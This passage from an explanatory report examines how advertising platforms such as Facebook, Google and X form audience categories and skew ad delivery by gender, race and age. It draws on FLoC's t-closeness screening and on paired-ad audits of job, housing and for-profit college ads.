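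The advertisers in that case picked the keywords, so software did not form the harmful category on its own. The case does show who used which sensitive terms and how, which the Facebook cases left open. The researchers could not estimate a rate for the whole platform, because X did not grant them automated access and they could study only a small number of advertisers.

Wired reported in 2025 that Display & Video 360, a Google tool for buying ads across the web, contained audience segments based on health conditions, covering hundreds of millions of devices. Mind Matters quotes the article as saying that one list linked more than 140 million mobile IDs to opioid use. According to the passage reproduced in Pinder (2025), Google's customers had uploaded these segments, so Google's software had not generated them. Some may still have originated as learned categories. One segment contained people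 "likely to have an Endocrine disorder", and "likely" suggests that a data company had inferred the condition from other information.

Google said that its policies did not permit the use of such segments. In November 2026 it added a rule that stops advertisers from targeting people by their interest in anything its ad network prohibits, including content that promotes hatred (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Prohibits Targeting Users Based On Prohibited Content Interests*). The rule restricts what advertisers may choose but does not cover which groups Google's own models may form.

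### What a search of the menu misses

Someone who searches a menu has to guess the right words. ProPublica looked for "Muslim haters", found nothing, and concluded that Facebook had no equivalent category for other religions. Within days, Slate found "Kill Muslim Radicals". By 2019 Facebook had blocked "Nazi", "Hitler", "white supremacy" and "Holocaust". Anyone who tried only those obvious terms would have been wrongly reassured, because "Goebbels" still worked. Two of the four investigations began with a tip from someone who had either come across a category by accident or known where to look.

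Keyword systems are even harder to search. Twitter let advertisers reach people who had posted about or searched for particular topics. The BBC's *Twitter apologises for letting ads target neo-Nazis and bigots* reported that the terms it accepted included "white supremacists" and "anti-gay". Advertisers could try almost any word, so outsiders had no finite list of entries to read.

Official audits in the European Union have relied on much the same check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors concluded that advertisers could select only from approved options, none of which used sensitive data. TikTok's auditors tested whether its system blocked ads with forbidden keywords. Both are reasonable tests of a menu, but the paper points out that the law also covers sensitive traits that a system infers from combinations of harmless data. A list of approved options can't show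 whether a system is making such inferences.

Meta has also been merging and removing its detailed targeting options, and on January 15, 2026 it stopped delivering ads that still used the discontinued ones (MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options*). According to Social Media Today, Meta said it removed earlier options because advertisers seldom used them, or because they were too narrow or touched on sensitive subjects. A shorter menu gives advertisers fewer ways to pick out a vulnerable group, but it also leaves investigators fewer category names to find.

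### Google's nameless cohorts

Google once built a system whose groups had no names. It had announced in 2020 that its Chrome browser would stop accepting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies follow a person from site to site. To replace them, it proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC). Each browser would belong to a cohort of thousands of browsers with similar recent history, and websites would see only the cohort's number.

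*Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) describes how Google's Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) grouped users. The browser listed the sites its user had visited over the past seven days and converted the list into a string of bits, using a method that tends to give similar lists the same string. A central server then grouped strings with the same beginning into cohorts of at least 2,000 members. This process grouped people by their behaviour, and nobody had decided what any of the groups meant. No part of it was trained to win clicks, and despite its name, it did not use federated learning.

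A cohort could nonetheless turn out to consist largely of people who had visited sites about, say, a particular illness. Google therefore screened the cohorts with a privacy measure called t-closeness. For each sensitive category of website, it compared the share of a cohort's members who had visited such a site with the share of all users who had. It blocked the cohort if, for any category:

Share of the cohort − Share of all users > t

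Google set t at 0.1, or ten percentage points. Suppose that 5% of all users visit a site about mental illness in a given week. If 400 people in a cohort of 2,000 did so, the cohort's share would be 20%, or 15 points above the average. Google would block that cohort, and websites would receive no number for its members. If only 280 did so, the share would be 14%, or 9 points above the average, and Google would allow the cohort.

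The test subtracts one share from the other, so it can miss large relative differences in rare traits. If only 0.1% of users visit sites about some uncommon disease, a cohort in which 9% do so is 8.9 points above the average and passes, although its members are 90 times as likely as the average user to visit one. A lower threshold would catch this cohort, but it would also block more cohorts and make the system less useful to advertisers. Google weighed protection against usefulness using browsing histories that Chrome users had synced with their accounts. In its 2021 trial, it formed 33,872 cohorts and blocked about 2.3% of them, or nearly 800.

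The screen also depended on a list of sensitive subjects, which Google took from its advertising policy and which included religion, politics, sexual interests and health. A commenter in the *Early design review for the FLoC API* by the W3C, which sets web standards, called for a list that did not depend on a single company and asked whether it should vary by region. Bennett Cyphers of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had the more basic objection that Google was classifying websites, even though demographic groups also differ in which ordinary sites they visit. Advertising companies could match cohort numbers with their own data about people and work out which cohorts were, for instance, mostly Black (Digiday's *‘We can’t un-FLoC ourselves’*).

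Berke and Calacci tested that possibility by applying Google's formula to the members' race and household income instead of the sites they visited. They rebuilt the algorithm and ran it on a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 American computers, whose owners had agreed to tracking and stated their race and income. They drew 520 samples from these records, each matching the US population on both traits. Every racial and income group's visits to the most popular sites differed from the overall pattern by far more than chance would explain. Yet cohorts that over-represented a race or income group by more than ten points were no more common than random assignment would have produced.

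This is only partly reassuring because the samples were small. They averaged about 22,000 computers, so most of the analysis used a minimum cohort size of 30 instead of 2,000. Black users made up 13% of a sample, and a cohort of 30 would fail the test if it had seven or more Black users. That happens by chance about 9% of the time, which makes a weak tendency to group people by race harder to detect. The researchers got similar results with a minimum of 2,000, but each sample then yielded only a handful of cohorts.

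Berke and Calacci offer three possible explanations for the result. The differences in browsing may have been too small to shape the cohorts, the algorithm may have grouped people by interests unrelated to race and income, or it may have been bad at grouping similar people. If it was bad at grouping, advertisers would have wanted a better version, which could have exposed more about race and income. The researchers also found a risk that no check of individual cohorts would reveal. Cohorts changed from week to week, and after four weeks more than 95% of the browsing records in their data had a unique sequence of cohort numbers. A tracking company could use that sequence to recognise the same computer on different sites.

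Google abandoned FLoC in early 2022 without much explanation. Google's screen had worked on unnamed cohorts because the company knew which sites each cohort's members had visited and had decided beforehand which subjects to look for. Berke and Calacci had to obtain a commercial dataset of browsing histories and rebuild FLoC before they could run even an approximate version of the same test.

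## Test ads that show the platform sorting its audience

Paired tests can reveal sorting by latent categories, which are not listed in any menu. Researchers took several years to develop this design. Two earlier studies had found troubling patterns in what ads appeared and who saw them, but neither could establish the cause with certainty.

### Arrest records and science careers

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, searched for her own name and got an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" Instant Checkmate, the public records company that placed the ad, had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutrally worded ads from the same company, although it had arrest records under their names.

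Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, followed this up by searching for the full names of 2,184 real people on google.com and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads supplied by Google. Their first names were ones that American parents had given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads for the Black-associated names contained the word "arrest", against 48% for the white-associated names. The figure was 86% for people called DeShawn and 23% for people called Jill. A few names broke the pattern, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" ads 81% of the time.

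On google.com, 92% of the company's ads for Black-associated names and 80% of those for white-associated names hinted at a criminal record. The larger difference was in which names got an ad at all. Of the 432 ads, 366 appeared for Black-associated names, whereas on Reuters the company's ads had appeared for more white-associated names than Black-associated ones.

Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad wording for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If that is right, the difference between the ads for DeShawn and Jill arose in Google's system, perhaps because people had clicked "arrest" ads more often when the name seemed Black. Sweeney could not test this explanation because the ads belonged to someone else. She could vary the name she typed, but not the bid or the wording.

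Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, did control the ad. They ran their gender-neutral campaign for careers in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) on Facebook in 191 countries. Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and about 2 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions. Women clicked at a higher average rate (0.167%) than men (0.131%).

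The researchers' evidence that women cost more to reach was that Facebook recommended higher bids for them. The campaign still paid about 12 cents for an average click from either sex, probably because it had one maximum bid for everyone and lost the more expensive auctions. Other explanations had less support. Women use Facebook at least as actively as men, and there was no clear sign that the gap was wider in countries where fewer women work or go to school. When the researchers tried to balance the audience by running separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook's system rejected the campaigns because US law does not allow a job ad to target one sex.

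Price is a good explanation for this result, but the researchers didn't run a different ad for comparison, so they couldn't rule out that Facebook was responding to something about the science ad. Similar STEM campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men, so the pattern was not unique to Facebook, but either price or something about the ads could also explain those results.

### Setting up a fair pair

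In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues made the missing comparison by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and changing one feature at a time.

The researchers first needed separate audiences with the same mix of people, because two ads with the same target audience might bid against each other. They generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers, with no number on more than one list, and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users to each. Since the numbers were random, any two lists should have contained similar proportions of men, women, football fans and so on. Some ads reached people abroad, so the researchers restricted delivery to the United States. They also repeated some experiments with all American adults as the target and found similar skews.

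All the ads in an experiment ran at the same time. Most had a budget of $20 a day and stopped after about six hours.

To measure race, the researchers used the voter records and swapped regions described earlier. Each of the two audiences had 400,000 white and 400,000 Black voters. A third audience had almost 1.8 million voters but no reversed version.

Even a balanced list can produce an unbalanced audience. More of the Black voters might have Facebook accounts, for instance, or the white voters might use theirs less. The researchers therefore reported a racial skew only when two ads, run at the same time to the same list, reached different proportions of each group.

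### Telling a difference from chance

Two identical ads would rarely reach exactly the same percentage of men, so the researchers needed a way to decide when a difference was too large to be luck. They used two calculations. The first gives a 99% confidence interval for one ad. If p is the share of men among the people the ad reached, n is the number of people reached, and z is 2.576, the interval runs between the two values of:

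(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If someone repeated the same experiment many times, about 99% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the underlying share. An earlier version of the paper used a simpler formula, p ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n], and some of its intervals ran below zero, which is impossible for a share. The researchers changed the method after Martin Goodson pointed out errors.

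The second calculation compares two ads:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audiences' sizes, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. If the two ads had the same underlying share of men, Z would be above 2.576 or below −2.576 about 1% of the time.

Suppose one ad reaches 43% men and the other 39%, and that each reaches 3,000 people. (The percentages come from one of the experiments below, but the audience sizes are invented.) The combined share is 41%, so the calculation is:

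Z = (0.43 − 0.39) ÷ √[0.41 × 0.59 × (1/3,000 + 1/3,000)] = 0.04 ÷ 0.0127 = 3.15

The difference is therefore statistically significant. If each ad had reached only 1,000 people, Z would be 1.82, and the same four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

With 3,000 people each, the confidence intervals are 40.7% to 45.3% for the first ad and 36.7% to 41.3% for the second. They overlap slightly, even though the difference is significant when the two ads are compared directly. Ali and colleagues warn that overlapping intervals don't show that two audiences are the same, although intervals that don't overlap do show that they differ.

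Testing many pairs also makes false alarms more likely. The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, which makes 55 pairs. Even if the platform treated all the jobs alike, testing every pair at the 1% level would produce an average of about one false alarm for every two sets of 55 comparisons. The researchers therefore divided the 1% by 55, which raises the required Z to about 3.7. Most of the differences between jobs still exceeded that threshold.

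Both formulas treat each person reached as an independent draw. This slightly understates the uncertainty, because one decision by the platform about an ad can affect thousands of people at once. Repeating an ad guards against this better than making a single run very large, and the researchers ran several versions of many of their ads.

### Money first, then pictures

Ali and colleagues first tested Lambrecht and Tucker's price explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The ad and its targeting never changed, so the budget must have caused the shift. This supports the price explanation and gives a rough size for the effect, with a fifty-fold increase in budget lowering the share of men by about ten percentage points.

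In the remaining experiments, the researchers kept the budget the same and changed the ad. They made one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, and first ran both with only a blank picture and a link. The audience was 48% men for the ad that linked to bodybuilding.com and 40% men for the one that linked to elle.com. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but when the researchers added the pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men on average and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women.

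The text also mattered. When the researchers put the bodybuilding picture above the cosmetics text, the audience was close to half men and half women. The cosmetics picture with the bodybuilding text still went mostly to women. Facebook's system evidently used both the picture and the text, and gave the picture more weight.

Price can't easily explain audiences that lean in opposite directions. A feedback loop still could, if men happened to click the bodybuilding ad in its first few minutes and the system then showed it to more men, without using any information about the picture.

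### Images that people could not see

The skew appeared as soon as the ads began to run, which was already evidence against a feedback loop. To test this further, the researchers let the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads run for six hours and 32 minutes, then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Neither men's nor women's click rates changed significantly. A small campaign might not reveal a small change in click rates, but it's hard to see how such a change could have reversed both audiences so quickly.

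The next experiment removed viewers' reactions almost entirely. The researchers chose five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. On a white background, these copies look like blank squares to a person, but the files still contain the pictures.

Facebook increased the contrast of the hidden pictures and made them visible if the researchers chose the Traffic objective, which asks for clicks. It left the pictures unchanged under the Reach objective, which asks for the ad to reach as many people as possible. The researchers targeted some of the ads at themselves and confirmed that they saw only white squares, both in the mobile app and on a desktop computer. Fully transparent pictures would have been cleaner, but Facebook treated the files as identical and rejected repeat uploads.

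They ran the ten visible pictures, the ten nearly transparent copies and five truly blank images together, with the same text, link and bidding strategy. The results for the two kinds of picture were:

| Target audience | Men reached by "masculine" pictures | Men reached by "feminine" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random phone-number lists | 43% | 39% |
| All US adults | 58% | 44% |

The transparent copies went to much the same audiences as the visible originals, with no significant difference. Among all US adults, the audiences for the two sets of transparent copies differed with a Z above 10, so this is very unlikely to be chance.

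Both ads looked like white squares, so viewers had no reason to respond to them differently, and a Facebook employee reviewing them would have had no reason to send them to different people. The relevant difference was in the image files, so software must have used the data in those files to choose the audience, without first measuring how people responded to these particular ads.

Clicks may still have played a part. The software may well have learned from responses to millions of earlier ads that certain kinds of picture do better with men, and then applied that to a new image. The experiment rules out feedback on the test ads themselves as the source of the skew, but it can't show what the model had already learned.

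The experiment also can't show what the software recognised. Facebook might have used a label such as "weightlifting", or only an embedding in which such pictures lie close together. Ali and colleagues don't know whether the classifier read the hidden picture directly or picked up faint traces of it in the nearly white version. The results are strong evidence that the system grouped ads by their content and acted on the grouping, but much weaker evidence about whether it contained any category resembling "things men like".

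The gap was wider when the ads could go to any American adult. The researchers had expected this, because a larger target audience gives the system more auctions in which to find the people it rates as suitable. The broad targeting that Meta now encourages may therefore allow more of this sorting than the narrow targeting it replaced.

### Jobs and houses

The researchers also advertised 11 kinds of job, each linked to real vacancies, because who sees a job ad matters more than who sees a cosmetics ad. Each job had five versions of the ad. Four showed a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth showed no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

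The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for the supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for the taxi ads. For the janitor ads, it was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Price could still matter because an ad that is popular with everyone does better in auctions, so it can win more of the expensive viewers, much as if it had a larger budget. But in the budget experiment, the share of men changed by only about ten percentage points. The lumber and supermarket ads differed by 75 points, with one reaching mostly men and the other mostly women, so the platform must have been treating men and women differently depending on the job.

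The results for race are less certain. For the job ads, the researchers used the large voter audience that had no reversed version, so every white voter lived in one set of regions and every Black voter in the other. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, this would look like a racial difference. The researchers recognised this problem in their housing experiment and removed it by running each ad to both an audience and its reversed version. A regional difference would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between the lumber and taxi ads, but it could account for some of it.

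The housing ads offered homes to rent or buy, at the cheap or luxury end of the market. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 73% Black, while the audience for an ad for cheap houses to buy was about 51% Black. The researchers also ran a generic ad that linked to Google's home page, and its audience was about as Black as that of the luxury rentals. By that standard, the ad for cheap houses was skewed toward white users. There was little skew by gender.

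Price is harder to rule out here, because none of the housing ads reached a mostly white audience and the budget experiment measured only gender. Ali and colleagues also caution that their ads for lumberjacks may not represent all such ads. But they did show that an employer or landlord can choose a broad audience and still reach a much narrower one.

### The person in the picture

The job experiment could not show whether the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested this with 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of age group (child, teenager, adult, middle-aged or elderly), gender (male or female) and race (Black or white). Each photograph appeared in an otherwise identical ad for a guide to careers in project management.

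An improved method for measuring race used voters from Florida as well as North Carolina. Fewer people travel between those states than between regions of the same state, and the share of deliveries outside the chosen areas fell from about 10% to less than 1%. Every ad ran in two copies, with the states reversed for the second.

Photographs of Black people reached audiences that were 73.8% Black on average, compared with 56.3% for photographs of white people. The researchers separated the effects of race, age and gender with a linear regression, which estimates how much the audience changes when one feature of the picture changes and the others stay the same. The model predicts an audience that is 57.0% Black for a photograph of a white adult man, and a share 18.1 percentage points higher if the man is Black. The features of the person pictured explained 62% of the variation between ads in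 the share of Black users.

Ads showing children went disproportionately to women. Ads showing teenage girls went mostly to men (56.6%). Men aged 55 and over received many more ads showing younger women than ads showing younger men, and the effect was weaker among older women.

Nobody asked for the ad to be delivered this way. It promoted a career guide, the list of voters was balanced, and an engineer is very unlikely to have written a rule that sends pictures of young women to men over 55. A model that predicts clicks could easily learn that pattern if those men had clicked similar pictures before. Kaplan and colleagues cite an earlier press report that Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, ran American ads featuring young women, and that Facebook delivered them disproportionately to middle-aged men.

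An auditor who compared only averages might have concluded that the gender of the person pictured didn't matter, because pictures of women were no more likely overall than pictures of men to reach women. The researchers found the pattern by looking at the viewer's age and gender together, along with the age and gender of the person pictured. An auditor can examine only the viewer traits that appear in Facebook's reports, so the same experiment could not have identified a group such as recently widowed men.

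The finding about men over 55 rests on one 24-hour campaign, with ten photographs for each combination of age and gender. More than 70% of the people reached were 45 or older, compared with 58% of the target list. To check whether their results depended on this, the researchers repeated the experiment with an upper age limit of 45. The effect of race became larger, and this time women did receive more of the pictures of women. The repeat couldn't test the pattern among older men, because it excluded everyone over 45.

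Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and background, any of which could have influenced delivery. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made artificial faces with StyleGAN 2, an image generator. They produced 50,000 random faces and used another program, Deepface, to estimate each one's age, gender and race. They worked out which changes to the generator's internal numbers would make a face appear older, female or Black while altering as little else as possible. They made 100 pictures from five starting faces.

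Pictures of Black adults now reached audiences that were 81% Black, compared with 50% for pictures of white adults. Pictures of young women again went disproportionately to men, despite the age limit. The faces were not perfectly matched, because making one look female also tended to give it a broader smile. Still, clothing and background are no longer plausible explanations for the effect of race.

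Finally, the researchers placed some of the faces in ads for the same 11 kinds of job that Ali and colleagues used. The audience for a lumber ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's. Across all the jobs, replacing a white woman's face with a Black woman's raised the Black share of the audience by 14.1 percentage points. The effect was smaller for men's faces but still significant. Changing the face from male to female had no consistent effect on the share of women in the audience.

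The researchers had declared these ads to Facebook as job ads, so its targeting restrictions applied, but the platform still sorted the audience. An employer who puts a Black worker in a recruitment ad to attract a wider range of applicants may mostly change who sees the ad.

### Tests and campaigns since 2024

Researchers still use paired ads, as Imana and colleagues did in 2025, and campaigners have taken a similar approach in Europe. Global Witness, a human rights organisation, paid to run real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, with gender-neutral wording and images, and found that Facebook showed them selectively to men or women. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with a lawyer who worked on the resulting case, reports that the Dutch human rights institute has since found that Meta discriminated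 by sex in showing job ads. The transparent images suggest that the neutral pictures may have contributed to the skew, since a picture that looks neutral to a person can still contain something that a classifier responds to. The wording of the vacancies could also have been enough to cause it.

A real campaign on Google Search produced a skew too. Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state government that was advertising advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, because women owned fewer of the state's businesses. From April to November 2024, the ads consistently went more to users whom Google labelled male. This is evidence that the problem affects public services and is not confined to Meta or to researchers' test ads. The cause is less clear, because search ads appear only when someone types a relevant query, and more men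 may have been searching. The study also had no second ad to compare, and Google's gender labels are guesses, with some users left as "unknown".

The largest body of evidence comes from inside Meta. In 2019, Facebook responded to a US government lawsuit by saying there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a role in discrimination. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) take it for granted that different ads reach different kinds of people, and call this intentional. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, one of them part-time.

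The study examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more versions of a campaign. Meta randomly decides which version each user is eligible to see, and its delivery system then chooses which of those users actually see it. For every test, the study compared the audiences' ages, genders, locations and activity, as well as the 72 numbers in the user embedding that Meta uses to rank ads. Outsiders can't see those numbers, which may capture differences that no demographic report would show.

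The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations and treated anything above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, where the standard deviation is about 0.5, that is a gap of about ten percentage points, such as 45% men in one audience and 55% in the other. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2. The researchers also applied the measure to 3,204 tests that compare people eligible to see an ad with a random control group. Only 0.16% of those differences exceeded 0.2, so the measure was not producing the imbalance.

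But the 22% figure doesn't isolate the effect of an ad's content, because advertisers can also use A/B tests to compare target audiences, budgets or objectives, any of which would change who sees an ad. When the researchers kept only tests in which all those settings matched, the imbalance fell considerably. They also required placement to match, because if Meta shows one ad mostly on Instagram and another mostly on Facebook, the ads will reach different people.

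Burtch and colleagues found no evidence of imbalance in the only three tests that met the strictest conditions, in 17 more from a two-year period, or in one they set up themselves. These results can be consistent with the skew in the lumber and supermarket ads, which also had matching budgets and target audiences. Advertisers usually compare similar versions of the same ad, such as two pictures of one pair of shoes, which gives a delivery system little basis for sending them to different people. Burtch and colleagues do not claim that matching the settings always prevents skew, and 21 tests would be too few to show it. Running the lumber and supermarket ads again under the study's strictest settings would be a more demanding check.

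## When a skewed audience counts as harm

When Global Witness advertised a mechanic's job on Facebook in the United Kingdom, 96% of the people who saw the ad were men. Facebook replied that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in", according to IZA World of Labor's *Facebook gets accused of failing to prevent sexist job advertising*. More men than women may want to repair cars, and more men have trained to do it. A mostly male audience could then mean that the system worked as intended and few women missed an ad they wanted to see.

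The paired tests described so far don't fully answer this objection. They show that the platform sorted people according to something in the ad, but lumber and supermarket jobs require different skills and attract different applicants, so sorting by skill or interest could produce much the same audiences as sorting by stereotype.

### The cost of equal delivery

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, give the objection a mathematical form. Suppose an advertiser pays α for a click, a viewer has a probability p of clicking, and the platform would earn β by showing that viewer the best alternative. The platform earns the most on average if it shows the ad whenever:

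α × p > β

In other words, p must be greater than β ÷ α. If β is the same for everyone, men and women face the same threshold. But if p exceeds it for more men than women, more men will see the ad, even though the rule doesn't mention gender and the model assumes the platform's predictions are exactly right.

Equal delivery, which researchers call statistical parity, means that the same share of men and women see the ad. To achieve it, the platform must change the click probability it requires for at least one group. Say the haulage firm bids $2 per click and the next best ad is worth 4 cents, so the firm's ad wins when a viewer's chance of clicking is above 2%. Of 100 men and 100 women online, 30 men and 10 women exceed that threshold. An equal audience of the same total size would contain 20 of each. Suppose the ten men who lose the ad each had a 2.5% chance of clicking and the ten women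 who gain it each have a 1.5% chance. The platform then shows each of those men a 4-cent ad instead of a 5-cent one, and each of those women a 3-cent ad instead of a 4-cent one, so it loses 20 cents in all. Some loss is unavoidable, because the original rule already made the most profitable choice for every viewer.

Baumann and colleagues simulated this loss with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, repeating each simulation 30 times. They kept men's average chance of clicking at about 4.8% and lowered women's in steps to 0.5%. At 0.5%, equal delivery cost the platform about 4% of what it earned from the auctions in which the ad competed. The objection is right that equal delivery costs the platform money, but in this simulation the loss was modest even when men were almost ten times as likely to click. The figure depends on how the researchers assumed click rates vary from person to person, and losses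 were larger in simulations with higher click rates and bigger differences between the groups.

Two other standards of fairness led to a loss of only about 0.01% in the same simulation. One, predictive parity, requires men and women who see the ad to click at the same rate. The other, equality of opportunity, requires the ad to reach the same share of men who would click on it as of women who would. Equality of opportunity answers the relevance objection most directly, since it doesn't require showing the ad to people who don't want it. But an outsider can't measure it, because delivery reports don't show who would have clicked on an ad they never saw.

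An auditor can compare men's and women's click rates, which for Lambrecht and Tucker's science ad gave no evidence that men were more interested. But this comparison can mislead, because a few very keen women could raise the women's average even if most of the women who missed the ad had no interest in it.

A platform generally can't meet all these standards of fairness at once. In the simulation, when men's and women's click rates differed, enforcing equal delivery widened the gap among those who saw the ad.

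### Jobs that need the same skills

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether ad audiences were skewed by gender for reasons other than qualifications. Employers in the United States may prefer qualified applicants, so a platform could argue that a skewed audience reflects who is qualified. To rule out that explanation, they advertised pairs of real vacancies with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differed in gender makeup. If a platform chose audiences by qualifications alone, both ads in a pair should have reached about the same proportion of women. If it had learned who usually works at each employer, or who usually responds to it, the ad for the employer with more women should have reached a higher proportion of women.

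| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees) | Netflix (35% of technical employees) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% at car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellery shops generally) |

Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, although the ads ran in North Carolina, and the sales figures describe whole industries. But the design only requires the figures to show correctly which employer in each pair has more women.

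The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, spending up to $50 on each. They used neutral wording and pictures of logos or offices, and asked both platforms to find people likely to respond or apply. They tested each pair on three audiences per platform.

On Facebook, the employer with more women reached a higher proportion of women in all nine trials, and every difference was statistically significant. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference. The other, a trial of the sales ads, had a Z of 2.15, where the threshold for significance was 1.96. The same pair of ads had a Z of at least 11 on Facebook. The paper is inconsistent about which way the LinkedIn audience leaned in that trial.

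The LinkedIn test is good evidence against a large skew, but it could easily have missed a small one. The platform doesn't report viewers' gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from location, as Ali and colleagues had done for race. LinkedIn also hides the location when two or fewer people in a county have seen an ad, which left 31% to 44% of each ad's audience unclassified in the one set of trials for which the paper gives full counts. Among the rest, women made up 49% of the audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. With about 450 classified people per ad, a gap had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

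If men and women differed greatly in their interest in these vacancies, a system that followed their interests should have produced a skew on LinkedIn too, not only on Facebook. But LinkedIn's users may differ from Facebook's, and its system may be worse at predicting their interests.

The researchers then repeated the Facebook tests with the Reach objective instead of asking for likely applicants. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine were still significant. Asking for likely applicants may therefore increase the skew, but it can't be the only cause.

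This design can't exclude a difference in taste between equally qualified people. For instance, more women than men may use Instacart to buy groceries, and so be more likely to click on an ad for a job there. Imana and colleagues accept that Facebook may be following engagement, but they argue that US law makes an exception for qualifications, and that a preference for one employer's ads is not a qualification. Following engagement can also be a problem for individuals, because a woman who would happily drive for Domino's may never see the vacancy if other women, whom the model treats as similar to her, seldom click on such ads.

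The legal argument is less secure than the measurement. The researchers say it is unclear whether Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers ad platforms. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what advertisers publish, and a platform might invoke it if an advertiser's chosen objective caused the skew. The Reach tests weaken that defence, since the skew persisted when the advertiser had asked only for a large audience.

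The method also requires employment figures for each workforce, broken down by group. It can find a learned category that follows a known division, such as the one between men and women in car sales, but it offers no way to choose a pair of ads for a latent category that nobody has noticed, because no such figures exist for it.

### When seeing the ad does the damage

A skewed audience for a job ad harms the people who don't see it, but an ad for a poor-quality college may instead harm the people who do. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) cite research finding that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often, and earn less, than comparable students elsewhere. They also cite accusations that these colleges aim their recruitment at racial minorities. In 2022, Black students made up 25% of students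 at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. They matched Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% were. The other pairs were American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State University, and Monroe College with Arizona State University. All six admitted at least about half of their applicants and offered part-time online degrees, so school grades or distance were less likely to explain who saw the ads. The first ads showed a campus or a logo, and their headlines differed only in the college's name.

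Each target audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina's records, and the researchers measured race using the same swapped regions as Ali and colleagues. In all six tests, the for-profit college's audience had a higher proportion of Black users. Five of the differences were significant and remained so after correction for multiple tests, though the threshold was more lenient than the one Ali and colleagues had used. In one of the tests comparing Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was seven percentage points.

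The researchers next copied the style of the colleges' real advertising, with a Black student in each for-profit ad and a white student in each public one. The gaps grew and were now significant for all three pairs. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap in one test was 11 points. These ads are closer to what people see, but they isolate the effect of the college less well, because the face in a picture changes an ad's audience by itself.

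Another experiment used DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. In one test, DeVry's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The gap was significant for two of the three pairs of universities. The ads also showed students' faces, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a university's history from that of its pictures.

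A supplementary test shows why the second ad in each pair is essential. With voters from Florida and North Carolina, the audience for one for-profit college's ad was about 52% Black. When the researchers swapped which state supplied the Black voters, it was 70%, so either figure alone would have been weak evidence about the college. They suspect that people in the two states use Facebook differently.

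The paired design controls for timing and competition, but it doesn't show whether Black users recognised the for-profit colleges more often or were more likely to click on their ads. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college could matter. They chose the pairs because years of racially targeted recruitment could have taught Meta's models to associate for-profit colleges with Black users.

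For this kind of ad, however, accurate predictions would not be much of a defence. If a college leaves many of its students with debts they can't repay, a system that is better at finding likely recruits will do more damage. A click predictor can't distinguish an interest that serves someone well from a susceptibility that somebody has exploited. The audit didn't follow anyone who saw the ads, so the evidence of harm comes from separate research on what happens to students. That research covers for-profit colleges in general and can't establish that every college in the test was a bad choice.

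After a legal settlement with the US government, Meta had introduced a correction for housing, job and credit ads, which advertisers had to declare. It did not require them to declare education ads. The skew in the college tests therefore arose outside the categories Meta had agreed to correct.

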